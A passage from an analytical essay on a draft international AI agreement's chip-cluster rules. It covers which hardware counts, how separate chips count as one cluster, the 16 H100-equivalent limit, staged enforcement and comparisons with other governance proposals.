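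A university might have two teaching rooms, each with 30 PCs that contain one RTX 4090. Neither room exceeds a limit alone, but one of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building", which suggests that rooms in one building count together. Together, the 60 cards provide about 20 H100-equivalents of computing power and 1,440 GB of memory. Unlike the café's customers, students may well use the cards to train models, though mostly small ones.

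A film rendering studio might have twelve machines with four RTX 5090s each, which is again about 20 H100-equivalents. This is closer to what the rule is meant to cover, because the studio's machines already share large jobs and run unattended overnight. The studio's owner could switch them to training a model with little change to the hardware, whereas a café owner would first have to take over all the PCs its customers use.

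The same wording applies to cards that nobody has switched on. A distributor with 38 boxed RTX 5090s in a warehouse has a co-located set of chips above the limit. This is sensible for H100s, since a hidden stockpile could become a cluster in weeks, but for gaming cards it would turn ordinary electronics warehouses into inspected facilities.

### Workstations, consoles, phones, cars and general-purpose chips

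The memory limit causes most of the problems with other devices. In some workstations, the main processor and the graphics processor share several hundred gigabytes of memory. An architect's office with three 512 GB machines would have 1,536 GB, so it could exceed the limit with little computing capacity. A definition of "accelerator memory" could hardly exclude shared memory, because the graphics processor can use it directly.

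One fix would be to apply the memory limit only to sets of chips with a combined speed of at least, say, 4 H100-equivalents. That would exempt the architect's office but still cover a set of ten H200s, which exceeds only the memory limit. Slow machines with plenty of memory would contribute little to the distributed training that the limit is meant to hinder.

Games consoles raise the same issue. The commentary is right that nobody would cross the threshold by accident with a few old consoles at home, but a shop with 81 new ones might, if each had 16 GB of shared memory. The draft also names NPUs as AI chips, so 161 people with 8 GB phones in a lecture hall would bring more than 1,280 GB of memory into one place. Scher and colleagues say that phone chips are easy to tell apart from AI chips, and the annex should exclude them by name.

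A self-driving car needs a fast computer to interpret its camera images. If that computer did 500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, its TPP would be 4,000, and a dealer with 64 such cars would exceed the compute limit. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, but these concern training runs and leave it unclear whether the car's own chips count. Excluding computers installed in working vehicles would keep the dealer's cars from counting towards the limit. The exclusion should end when someone removes the computers, because a rack of them would be an AI cluster.

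General-purpose processors (CPUs), which run a computer's ordinary programs, are a harder case because makers have added matrix-multiplication units to some of them. If a server CPU did 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, its TPP would be 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's, and 159 of them would exceed the compute limit. A data centre that handles bank payments could easily have more. If the servers' main memory also counted as accelerator memory, three servers with 512 GB each would exceed the memory limit.

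A pure capability test would therefore extend the regime to much of the world's ordinary computing. The drafters accept some of this, noting that military and intelligence data centres may exceed 16 H100-equivalents without doing any AI work, and Article VII allows lighter monitoring for sensitive sites. But Article V calls for states to keep AI chips apart from other hardware, which makes no sense if the CPUs in every server count as AI chips. Excluding CPUs below a certain speed would preserve the distinction, and the annex could add any CPU model that became fast enough to compete with a GPU.

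Owners of reprogrammable chips, known as FPGAs, can rearrange the circuits after manufacture, so the same chip may process radio signals one month and run a neural network the next. A test based on a chip's intended purpose would miss them. The draft's phrase about repurposed hardware covers them, but "effectively" needs a numerical definition. Inspectors could count an FPGA at the highest TPP that anyone has demonstrated on that model, however it is currently configured. A chip that can only calculate the function used in bitcoin mining can't train a neural network, so a good capability test excludes it.

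### Homes, privacy and products built to fit an exemption

The main arguments for exempting consumer hardware are privacy and practicality. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. Their plan for locating chips lists "Never" as the time for registering single H100-equivalents and marks no method as useful for finding them. To count individual gaming cards, inspectors would have to enter homes or watch what people did on their own machines.

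The plan could still affect people at home, because it would require location tracking in the firmware (built-in software) of any chip that receives performance or security updates. The drafters expect this to work mainly on individuals, since a capable state could get round it. If "chip" includes gaming cards, people would have to disclose where they live to keep their PCs secure. Limiting the requirement to listed data-centre chips would avoid this.

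Pressure to regulate chips in people's homes could also grow over time. The drafters estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to the level of a single RTX 5090 in about 3.3 years to give the same protection. The draft restricts AI research partly to avoid this.

Opponents of an exemption reply that chip makers will design products to fit it, as they already do for export limits. Tang and Tran describe the H20 as a chip tailored to China, at the upper bound of what Chinese firms could legally buy. The RTX 4090 is only about 10 percent above the American limit of 4,800, so a slightly slower version would qualify as an exempt gaming card. An exemption based on labels alone would be even easier to meet, since a company could sell a data-centre chip under a gaming brand.

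A full exemption would also apply regardless of quantity. Ten thousand RTX 5090s in one building amount to more than 4,200 H100-equivalents, but they would count as zero. On the drafters' assumptions, they could reach the Strict Threshold in under three days, or six with 32-bit totals. Slow links between the cards would lengthen these times, but only a slowdown of more than a hundredfold would restore the two years the drafters had in mind.

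A per-chip floor, which would exempt chips below a certain TPP, is more precise. But a floor set just above the fastest gaming card could also exempt data-centre chips such as the H20. If the H20 has a sixth of the H200's computing power, as Tang and Tran report, its TPP is about 2,600, less than half that of an RTX 5090. Yet it has 96 GB of memory and runs trained models faster than an H100. The exemption would therefore also need a memory ceiling, perhaps 32 GB. The floor would need frequent revision because gaming cards are getting faster. TPP nearly tripled between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, two generations later, and another increase of that size would take a single gaming card past one H100-equivalent.

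Sales tracking doesn't intrude on homes and puts the work on sellers. Under the draft, states would make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales "in excess of 1 H100-equivalent". Taken literally, this excludes the sale of a single H100, so the wording should be "at least". It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each chip or each purchase. If it applies to each chip, no current gaming card qualifies. If it applies to each purchase, a sale of three RTX 4090s just qualifies but a sale of two RTX 5090s doesn't, so a buyer could collect 38 RTX 5090s in 19 unrecorded purchases.

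Catching that buyer would mean linking purchases by name or payment card. Tang and Tran describe the same problem with rented computing power. Members of their working group estimated that if users could split a job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower, and providers would then collect more data on innocent researchers and companies. The drafters decided against registering every sale because they expect few loose H100-class chips to remain once states have listed their clusters. This argument doesn't apply to gaming cards, most of which were never in a cluster. For them, recording wholesale and bulk orders would be more proportionate than registering every buyer.

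Counting consumer cards only in bulk fits the three businesses best. One version would count them when a machine contains more than two, or when a site has more than 100. The café's 40 cards and the university's 60 would not count, while the studio's 48 would, because each machine has four. Inspectors could check this by opening a few cases, without looking at anyone's files. However, this rule would leave more computing power outside monitored facilities. A hundred RTX 5090s in separate PCs provide 42 H100-equivalents, which could in theory reach the Strict Threshold in about nine months, though ordinary office networks would make the run much slower.

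Future cards could reduce that risk with a technical lock. In 2023 the American government asked for designs that would let a limited group of chips work together at full speed while restricting outside traffic. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that would recognise each other by cryptographic signatures and could exchange no more than 1 GB a second with other hardware in at least one direction. A treaty would need much smaller groups, since 256 H100s are sixteen times the draft's limit. Gaming cards could be limited to groups of one or two, which would hardly affect players. The lock would have to resist tampering by the owner, and it would not restrict cards that people already own.

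## When separate chips count as one cluster

The draft's size limit applies to a set of chips, so its effect depends on which chips count as one set. Twenty-four H100s in one room exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but the same number owned by strangers in different countries should not. American chip controls mostly avoid this question because they apply to products. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters add up performance only across the chips on a single circuit board. A treaty limit has to apply to the total across rooms, buildings and sometimes cities.

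Article II does this with the term "networked cluster". Chips form one if they meet any of three tests:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

Two servers in one building therefore count as a cluster even if no cable connects them, and chips on different continents count as one if they share a job. Scher and colleagues list five examples of covered clusters, including every supercomputer and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 AI chips. All five are groups of chips in one place, so the draft gives no example of the other two tests.

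The wording also contains a drafting error that would make the tests unnecessary. It defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit, and "any set" literally includes the strangers' chips. The drafters can't have meant this, because Article V lets small stockpiles stay outside monitored facilities as long as nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would fix it.

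### Chips in the same place

Co-location is the easiest test to check. An inspector who can enter a building can count the chips in it, whether or not they are switched on, without studying the network or finding out what the chips are doing. A second inspector should get the same count. The owner can't change it by unplugging a cable or installing different software.

The draft doesn't specify how close together the chips must be. Its three-server example suggests that the unit is a building, but a data-centre campus may have several halls a few metres apart with fibre running between them, and a single office tower may house fifty unrelated companies.

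American export controls use volume instead. The Federal Register describes a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 10^17 operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Officials added that computers connected over the internet at long distances don't qualify. A volume limit is precise, but an owner can get round it by spacing the racks further apart. This loophole matters more for the draft, whose limit is only two servers, than for a supercomputer that fills a hall.

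Counting all the chips on a plot of land with a single address as one cluster might work better than either. This would include every hall on a data-centre campus, and the owner couldn't change the total by rearranging racks. But it would also count university departments' servers together, even though the departments may not know about each other's equipment.

### Links faster than 25 Gbit/s

The second test covers chips in different places. The drafters wanted a limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident but that would still stop owners from joining small clusters to train a dangerous model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says they chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

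*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that conventional training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, requires each group of chips to exchange about 100 GB a second (800 Gbit/s) with the others. It estimates that inference, or answering users' questions, requires about 1 MB a second (0.008 Gbit/s). The draft's limit is thus about a thirtieth of what conventional training needs at that scale and 3,000 times what inference needs.

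Smaller models need less bandwidth. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on two servers with four chips in total, traffic between the servers averaged 2–3 GB a second (16–24 Gbit/s) over a link that could carry 100 Gbit/s. Four chips are too few to concern a treaty, but the example shows that the 25 Gbit/s threshold is ambiguous. The servers exceed it if "bandwidth" means the link's capacity, but not if it means average traffic during training.

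The speed of a link usually means its capacity. This is also the safer meaning, because an inspector can read capacity from the network cards, switches and cables, and it doesn't depend on how much data the owner was sending that day. For a link that leaves the site, the telecom company's contract should give the speed.

Traffic measurements can still provide supporting evidence. In one comparison by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic between servers as inference. An inspector could see that difference from the volume alone, so the owner could keep the data encrypted. However, some innocent activity would look suspicious. Loading a model onto the chips briefly pushed traffic above the 1 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest as a ceiling for inference, and generating images came close to it.

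The measurements are also unreliable if the owner can tamper with the meter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's meter is software that runs on the owner's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". Inspectors would need tamper-resistant equipment on every link. That is feasible in a monitored facility, but it doesn't help much with the cluster test, which is meant to decide which sites outside those facilities should have been declared.

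Even if everyone agrees to use capacity, the 25 Gbit/s figure needs two clarifications. The first is whether to count one direction or both. A standard 25 Gbit/s Ethernet port can send and receive at that speed simultaneously, so it exceeds the limit, at 50 Gbit/s, if both directions count, but is exactly at the limit if only one does.

The other problem is that the draft adds up the bandwidth between all the separate servers in a set. Thirty homes with 1 Gbit/s connections could then total 30 Gbit/s, although no two of them can exchange data faster than 1 Gbit/s. That defeats the purpose of choosing a figure above the speed of home internet. Applying the limit to the connection between each pair of sites would avoid this.

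### Chips networked to work together

The third test depends on what the chips do, regardless of link speed. It covers joint training that the other two tests miss. However, it is much harder to check, because a server doing part of a large job looks the same as a server working alone. An inspector would have to look at job schedules, software settings and logs, compare traffic at different sites, and interview staff. Most of this evidence is available only to someone who already has access to the site.

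MIRI acknowledges that if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny doing anything prohibited. A challenge inspection might produce evidence linking the site to others, but the owner could make that evidence harder to find.

The test is also broad, because "workloads" need not involve training or even AI. Suppose a company answers chatbot questions from ten cities, with two H100s in each, and sends every question to the nearest free site. It has arguably networked 20 H100s to perform a workload together. The test could also cover volunteer computing projects, in which people lend their home computers to a scientific calculation. Sixty volunteers with RTX 4090 gaming cards would supply about 20 H100-equivalents. If those cards count as AI chips, Article V would require the state to collect them and put them in a declared facility.

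Limiting the test to chips that train or modify the same model would exclude both examples. This would reduce safety only slightly under an agreement that allows people to keep running existing models. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, but they could ignore most of the world's shared computing.

### Two servers, a third server and a second building

Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so they can stay where they are no matter how fast the link between them is. One more AI chip in the building would put the set over the limit, even a graphics card in a designer's PC if gaming cards count. Replacing a failed H100 could also put the set over, because broken chips still count and the total would be 17.

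A third server in the same building brings the total to 24 and creates a covered cluster, even if the new server sits in a locked room with no network connection. The authorities should know about the server before it arrives, because transfers need prior approval. American exporters have no such warning. One complained, in comments on the supercomputer rule summarised in the Federal Register, that the operator of a Chinese computer below the threshold could quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. Officials replied that they didn't expect exporters to obtain statements from every computer user in China, and would keep adding known supercomputer operators to a public list.

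Shared buildings are more awkward. Suppose two companies each rent space for 12 H100s in the same commercial data hall. The definition has no ownership criterion, so the 24 chips would count as one cluster and both companies would have to accept monitoring. The company that arrived first would become subject to monitoring only when the second moved in.

There are good reasons to count chips in the same hall as one cluster even when they belong to two different tenants. The tenants could be fronts for one buyer, and a technician could connect neighbouring racks in an afternoon. But neither tenant can be expected to know what the other has installed. The hall's operator is better placed to find out because it supplies the power and controls the space, so the state should make the operator responsible for the declaration. The alternative is to treat locked and unconnected areas as separate clusters,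 but inspectors would then have to keep returning to look for new cables, which might be as much work as monitoring both tenants.

Suppose one company has 12 H100s in each of two buildings several kilometres apart. If a 100 Gbit/s fibre link connects the buildings, the chips form a covered cluster of 24, even if the company never uses the link. If the buildings have only a 1 Gbit/s internet connection, the chips count as two small sets that may stay outside monitored facilities, unless the company uses both sets for one job. With the slower connection, the chips' legal status therefore depends on the software they run, and an inspector outside either building would see no difference.

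The annex could include an ownership test that requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total to report where the chips are, without having to move them. This would miss an owner who used several companies to hide the total, but it would give inspectors a list of places to visit. A retailer with one AI chip in each of its shops would have to file a form, which is a modest burden compared with losing the chips.

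Article V says that small stockpiles must not be "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring", but inspectors can't detect rotation from a single visit because the site may be under the limit that day. They would need to record serial numbers and compare them across sites and visits. But the draft requires serial numbers only for chips in covered clusters, and only where the numbers are available.

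The phrase "to defeat monitoring" also makes the owner's motive part of the offence. A university might move a server between departments every term for honest reasons. The transfer rule avoids this difficulty because if a chip turns up at a new site without notice and approval, the move broke the rules whatever its purpose.

For approved moves, the annex could count a chip at every site where it had been in the previous 90 days, which is also how often states must update their registers. Rotating chips between sites would then raise the total at each site instead of hiding it. The rule would need an exception for owners who replace old servers, because it would otherwise count both the old and new ones for 90 days.

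### Two earlier bandwidth rules

The United States has used link speed in two earlier rules, and neither lasted long. The table compares them with the draft.

| Rule | Which links count | Link speed | Size or speed condition | How the conditions combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, October 2022 | All of one chip's inputs and outputs, except to volatile memory | At least 600 GB/s (4,800 Gbit/s) | TPP of at least 4,800 | A chip must meet both |
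| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The network between machines in one data centre | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations a second | A cluster must meet both and be in one place |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | The links between separate servers | Over 25 Gbit/s | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Fast links are one of three ways to form a cluster, which must also exceed the size limit |

The 2022 rule was part of an effort to limit China's access to advanced chips for military and surveillance uses, according to the Federal Register. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the rule's link condition as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB a second or more. This rate counts data moving in both directions, whereas the draft doesn't specify whether to count one direction or both.

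Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, has links of about 600 GB a second, so it was right at the limit. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence. The slower links made the chips less efficient in large groups, but people could still use them that way. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's Strict Threshold.

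American officials concluded that chips outside the 2022 rule could offer "nearly comparable" training capability, and in October 2023 they dropped the link condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributed the change to public comments, new technology and a review of the old rule's effects. CSET noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link condition. The new rule used processing speed and performance density instead.

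Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed the same month, used bandwidth to define a cluster rather than a chip. It required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. The initial definition covered machines in one data centre with links of over 100 Gbit/s and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, more than 6,000 times the draft's limit. The link condition probably made little difference at that size, because few buyers would put 100,000 AI chips in one data centre with slow links. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it provides little evidence of how the definition would have worked over time.

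The order counted machines that were "transitively connected", meaning that a connection through other machines was enough. If site A has a fast link to site B, and B has one to site C, all three would be connected in this sense. The draft leaves this point open and should adopt the same principle for its bandwidth test. Otherwise, an owner could argue that A and C are separate clusters.

The A800 and H800 episode counts less against the draft than it first appears to. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so slowing the links was enough to exempt it. Under the draft, slowing the links between servers in the same building doesn't exempt them, because they still form a cluster by co-location. The lesson does apply to chips in different buildings, where the bandwidth test matters most. Owners there can respond even more easily than Nvidia did, because they only have to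 order a slower connection between their sites, while Nvidia had to bring out new products.

Training over slow links has also improved enough to weaken any test based on bandwidth, as Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) illustrates. Negotiators could lower the 25 Gbit/s threshold only a little before it reached the speeds of ordinary office and home connections. The test is still worth keeping because a fast private link between two sites is good evidence that someone intends to use them together, though the lack of one is much weaker evidence that they are separate.

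### The memory limit added in 2026

In April 2026, MIRI announced the limit on accelerator memory, which doesn't depend on links. The third test already banned training one model across many small sites, but MIRI recognised that this ban would be hard to enforce if every site was below the size limit and looked harmless on its own.

Memory is easier to verify than joint use because an inspector can look it up from the chip's model number, without relying on what the owner says about how the chips are connected or used. For chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, the memory limit reduces the number that an owner can keep at an undeclared site. This makes a secret network more expensive and more spread out, even when inspectors can't prove that its sites are connected.

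MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. A determined state could pay twice as much, but each additional site needs space, electricity and technicians, any of which could lead to discovery. This is partly why the draft protects and rewards whistleblowers.

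These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. They also depend on the balance between memory and speed in the chips an evader can get, which changes with each generation. MIRI's own estimate supports the claim that the amendment makes evasion harder to afford and to hide, but not MIRI's claim that it "closes" the loophole. The amendment still depends on whistleblowers, challenge inspections and the initial search for existing chips to expose a secret network. The search is especially important because an evader can only spread out chips the authorities haven't found.

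## How large a cluster may stay outside monitoring

The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow outside monitored facilities. The time a run takes is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × utilisation)

An H100's peak rate on 8-bit numbers is 1,978 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation. Under that assumption, sixteen H100s do 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 operations a second, or about 1.58 × 10^16. They reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

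The table applies the same formula to other cluster sizes. Prices assume $500,000 for sixteen chips, as in 2025.

| H100s | Price of the chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP, 8-bit | Time to 10^22 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $250,000 | 15 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 16 | $500,000 | 7.3 days | 15 days | 2 years | 4 years |
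| 64 | $2 million | 1.8 days | 3.7 days | 6 months | 1 year |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 28 hours | 56 hours | 117 days | 234 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours | 12 days | 23 days |

The 8-bit columns are the safer basis for a rule because the owner chooses the number format and the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. The utilisation figure leaves some margin. At 30 percent utilisation, sixteen H100s would need 3.3 years to reach the Strict Threshold.

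### Why two years

The formula's limit of 16 H100s depends on the two-year standard. A one-year standard would allow 32, and a four-year standard would allow 8. Scher and colleagues call a two-year run "somewhat impractical" and say little more about the choice. The choice has some merit, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years and a two-year run would use up much of their working life. Anyone who knew about the run would also have two years to report it.

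The drafters expect that the agreement may have to last for decades. An owner of sixteen chips could complete ten runs at the Strict Threshold in twenty years, so the size limit only delays such runs. The drafters can tolerate this because they set the Strict Threshold below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. A run ten times as large would take the same sixteen chips twenty years.

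The limit protects the draft's lower training thresholds much less. Anyone with sixteen H100s can exceed the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week without the approval the draft requires. Scher and colleagues accept this. To make a run of that size take two years, they would have to set the limit at 0.16 H100-equivalents, roughly one RTX 3090 gaming card.

The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models is also weak outside monitored facilities, since sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days. Their 1,280 GB of memory is a partial obstacle, because it is enough to train only about 80 billion parameters by the usual method, and many of the leading open models are larger. Owners can still modify the larger models with methods that train only a small number of added parameters.

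### Private owners and detection

The drafters also noted that very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so a limit of 16 applies mainly to companies, universities and governments.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that states could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible.

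Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain the difficulty in terms of cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

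Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also poor at revealing small clusters, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents. They caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

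Even so, the draft's limit is about 600 times lower than that figure. Nobody could reliably spot a cluster of 17 H100s from outside. In their assessment, the drafters list no use for satellites or power monitoring at this size, and would rely mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers to check on another state.

A limit far below what satellites can detect is still useful because most owners will obey the law and declare their chips. It also makes violations easier to prove. If a whistleblower leads inspectors to 40 H100s in a warehouse, the inspectors only have to count the chips to establish a breach. Under a limit of 10,000, the warehouse would be legal, and the inspectors would have to prove that someone had used the chips for a banned run.

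### The case for 64 and the case for 8

One online reader of the proposal thought a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years for such a run at 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough if an unmonitored cluster needed about 50 years to train one. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the reader arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s.

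MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from the starting point, because 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the Strict Threshold. It also recommended using the 8-bit rate, which would halve the reader's times. Another reader objected that algorithms had improved by much more than a factor of ten over the previous 50 years. The drafters use a threefold annual gain, at which a tenfold improvement takes about two years, so the first reader's tenfold allowance depends on the ban on AI research working almost perfectly.

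The reader's argument is really against the Strict Threshold. If models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP are safe, Article IV bans many harmless training runs, and negotiators should raise the training limit first. Raising only the hardware limit would let unmonitored owners complete a banned run in six months. If the memory limit rose in proportion, it would reach 5,120 GB, enough to train a model of about 320 billion parameters by the usual method. Past models' safety record is also weak evidence for a fixed computing limit, because algorithms keep improving.

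Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible tighter limit. This would double the time needed to reach the Strict Threshold, from two years to four. It would also be simple to explain, since it equals one standard H100 server. If the memory limit also fell to 640 GB, an unmonitored cluster could no longer hold the largest open models without compressing them or using slower memory.

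Halving the limit from 16 would burden everyone who owns two servers. States would have to find and move many more small clusters, which are already hard to detect. An evader could split the same number of chips among twice as many sites, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't stop a determined state. Halving the limit therefore looks worthwhile only if inspectors already enforce the limit of 16 well.

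### Size limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Only three regulate clusters above a stated size: the draft agreement, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two would require licences for clusters above a certain number of operations per second.

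The table shows those rates as numbers of H100s at 16-bit precision. It also shows how long the largest unregulated cluster under each proposal would take to reach that proposal's training limits, using the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit training and 50 percent utilisation.

| Proposal | Clusters regulated above | Training runs regulated above | Training runs banned above | Time to reach regulated level | Time to reach ban |
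|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 16 H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 7 days | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 3 years | 320 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 4 months | 32 years |

The draft agreement has the lowest size limit for unmonitored clusters, but it also leaves the least time before such a cluster could break the training rules. This is because its training ban starts at a level a thousand times lower than in the other two proposals, while its size limit is only about 6 to 60 times lower. Under *Keep the Future Human*, an unmonitored cluster would need 32 years to break the rules. The draft agreement would have to lower its limit to a single H100 to match that.

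The other two proposals also ban clusters outright above a certain size. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). The draft agreement sets no maximum size for a monitored cluster, because inspectors are supposed to control how its owner uses it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above a certain size. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible ceiling for one run and 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure that regulators have used for clusters. It also proposes a cap on how many chips can communicate during training, but gives no number.

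Another of their mechanisms could partly replace a size limit. Each chip would have a licence for a fixed number of operations and would stop or slow down sharply once it had used them. Under a size limit, an owner can complete a larger run by waiting longer, but a licence would prevent this unless an authority renewed it. An owner could still divide a run among many licensed chips, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that cluster size limits may also be needed. Licensing through firmware would be quick to introduce, but a well-resourced state might be able to tamper with it.

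*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by RAND researchers Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), uses a much larger scale. It describes six ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, devices attached to them and interviews with staff. The paper covers only "large-scale" activity, which it defines as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. A practical threshold might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the paper.

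Baker and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out smaller clusters. To cover them, inspectors would have to intrude on modest computing facilities and perhaps on consumer hardware. Inspectors would also need more precise methods, because many verification methods rely on random samples and estimates, so a small violation can be indistinguishable from measurement error.

That definition sets the scope of a study and isn't a proposed treaty limit, but it shows how far the draft goes beyond what those methods were designed to check. Two thousand H100s could complete 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Strict Threshold, in about two months. A regime that ignored all smaller clusters could not enforce the draft's training ban.

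Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would make the limit depend on the type of chip. Some chips would have a secure supervising processor that enforces agreed rules, and clusters of chips without this processor would be capped in size. They give no number for the cap. States would lower it if they struggled to oversee these clusters or if the clusters proved capable of more dangerous work than expected, and could raise it if oversight went well. Chips with the secure processor are not yet available, so this design can't replace the draft's limit for existing chips.

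### Applying the limit in stages

The drafters don't expect states to find every cluster of 17 chips at once. An appendix to the draft agreement sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break the training ban soonest. Because a few large data centres hold most AI chips, the early stages would bring most of the world's AI computing power under monitoring.

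| Deadline | Clusters that must be under monitoring | Time for a cluster of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time when the smallest clusters in its size range could first complete a banned run, so clusters near the top of the range could finish one long before the deadline. An owner with 9,900 H100s could do more than eight times the Strict Threshold's FLOP before monitoring is required on day 10. An owner with 990 could do the same by day 100, and an owner with 99 could do about six times the threshold by the end of year two.

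States could close much of this gap by freezing training everywhere on the first day. The appendix requires all owners of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to report them to their own government at the start, though monitoring comes later. The government could order those owners to stop large training runs and keep records until inspectors arrived. This wouldn't stop an owner who hid a cluster, but owners who reported theirs would gain little from the staged timetable.

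The timetable also conflicts with Article V's 120-day deadline for consolidating all covered clusters. A government that found an undeclared cluster of 50 H100s on day 300 would be ahead of the appendix's schedule but six months past the Article V deadline. Since the articles are the legal text, a rival could accuse the government of a violation even if it had searched in good faith.

The commentary on Article V suggests a third timetable, in which data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days, those above 10,000 would have another 30, and smaller ones would follow. This is much slower for large sites than the appendix, which would have inspectors at all of them on the first day. Scher and colleagues say this alternative might better match how fast inspectors can work, but warn that delay gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

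Negotiators could resolve the conflict by giving owners and governments separate duties. Owners would have to report every covered cluster by a short deadline, and governments would have 120 days to register and secure everything reported. The search for unreported clusters would continue until the end of year two, and a government would be in breach only if it had concealed a cluster or failed to look. The final text should also fix each cluster's size as of the day of signature. Otherwise, an owner with 1,200 H100s could split them into two groups of 600 and delay monitoring by 90 days. Article V bans splitting up clusters only when the split takes chips out of the regime entirely or is meant to evade the duty to consolidate, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to this case.

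### Running a model on an unmonitored cluster

The size limit is designed to slow training and does much less to restrict inference. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who helped draft the agreement, points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it can take only a few. Barnett puts the size of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte.

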